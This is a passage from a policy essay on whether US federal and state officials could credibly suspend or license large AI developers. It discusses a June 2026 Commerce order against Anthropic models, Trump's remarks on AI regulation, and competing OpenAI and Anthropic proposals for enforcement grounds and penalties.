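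Both worries could apply to the same government. Officials could spare a friendly company that had faked its tests and suspend a critic over a minor flaw. Every large developer would then learn to stay on good terms with the president, which would deter criticism without improving safety. ARI asks for penalties that are not "subject to political whims", which would require writing the grounds for penalties in advance and applying them to everyone.

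State officials could misuse such a power too. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that in September Florida's attorney general proposed criminal sanctions that would include suspending an AI company from operating in the state. Closing a developer in one state is much less disruptive than closing it everywhere, so the threat is more believable. An ambitious attorney general could use it against a company unpopular with local voters, and the company would have to fight separate cases in several states.

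### The evidence from June 2026

The June order is strong evidence against the claim that officials never act against a very large AI company. Commerce acted even though a recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and the company had just filed confidentially to list its shares.

The financial damage seems to have been limited. The forecasting company FutureSearch put the low end of its 90-day forecast for Anthropic's value at about $627 billion while the order was in force, and raised it toward $720 billion after Commerce lifted the controls. Its median stayed near $1.1 trillion. This is one forecaster's model, but it suggests that investors can distinguish the suspension of two models from the failure of the company.

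The order is much weaker evidence that officials would revoke a whole firm's license. It left Anthropic's main business open and lasted only 18 days. The administration was also already in a dispute with Anthropic, and might not act against a company it likes.

People who fear misuse can point to that dispute, in which one of two courts found retaliation, and to how the order ended. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Developers could not test a model against that phrase before releasing it. The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that after June nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission to release a model. A company in that position can't tell safety enforcement from punishment. The uncertainty may make developers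 careful for a while, but it rewards them for lobbying at least as much as for testing.

### Trump's remarks and the developers' own proposals

In September Trump came close to making the argument about size himself. Two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, Trump wrote that regulation of the industry, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports. A president with these views probably wouldn't approve revoking a large developer's license on safety grounds. After the June order, however, developers can't safely predict his administration's decisions from his remarks.

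The leading developers disagree about whether the government should be able to block a model. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would have the Commerce Department's AI center test models, but "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. In September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He called for mandatory national rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but didn't propose giving an agency the power to stop it. The Next Web objected that large developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, so the rules would mainly burden smaller ones.

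Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that the government should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, which goes beyond the bills then before Congress. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. The accusation has some merit, since a new competitor would find it harder to pay for evaluators and reports. But the proposal would cover only companies with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, so it would spare most startups.

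The detailed proposal, from Anthropic (2026), lists four violations that an agency could act on:

- The developer hasn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator wasn't qualified or independent.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
- The developer's own risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

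The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To keep the agency from misusing these powers, lawmakers could require it to go to court for any of them. In an emergency, it could act before going to court, but the measure would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. Lawmakers could also forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk.

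That last limit would protect dangerous companies as well as disfavored ones. If a government laboratory found that Marlow 4 could help make a virus, but Marlow and its evaluator had both concluded that the model was safe, the agency could do nothing unless it showed that the evaluation was flawed. Congress could let a government test count as a fifth ground, provided that the agency published the method in advance and used it on every comparable model. A president who wanted to punish one developer would then have to find a test that only that developer's model failed.

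The ban on releasing further models is the most credible threat in the proposal. Like the cap on TD Bank's assets, it takes nothing away from existing customers, so officials would have little reason to fear blame. It would hurt the developer badly, because rivals would overtake it within months. The ban is a suitable penalty for a large company that has lied about its tests or ignored its auditor. It would not stop sales of a dangerous model already on the market, so a regulator would also need the power to suspend that model.
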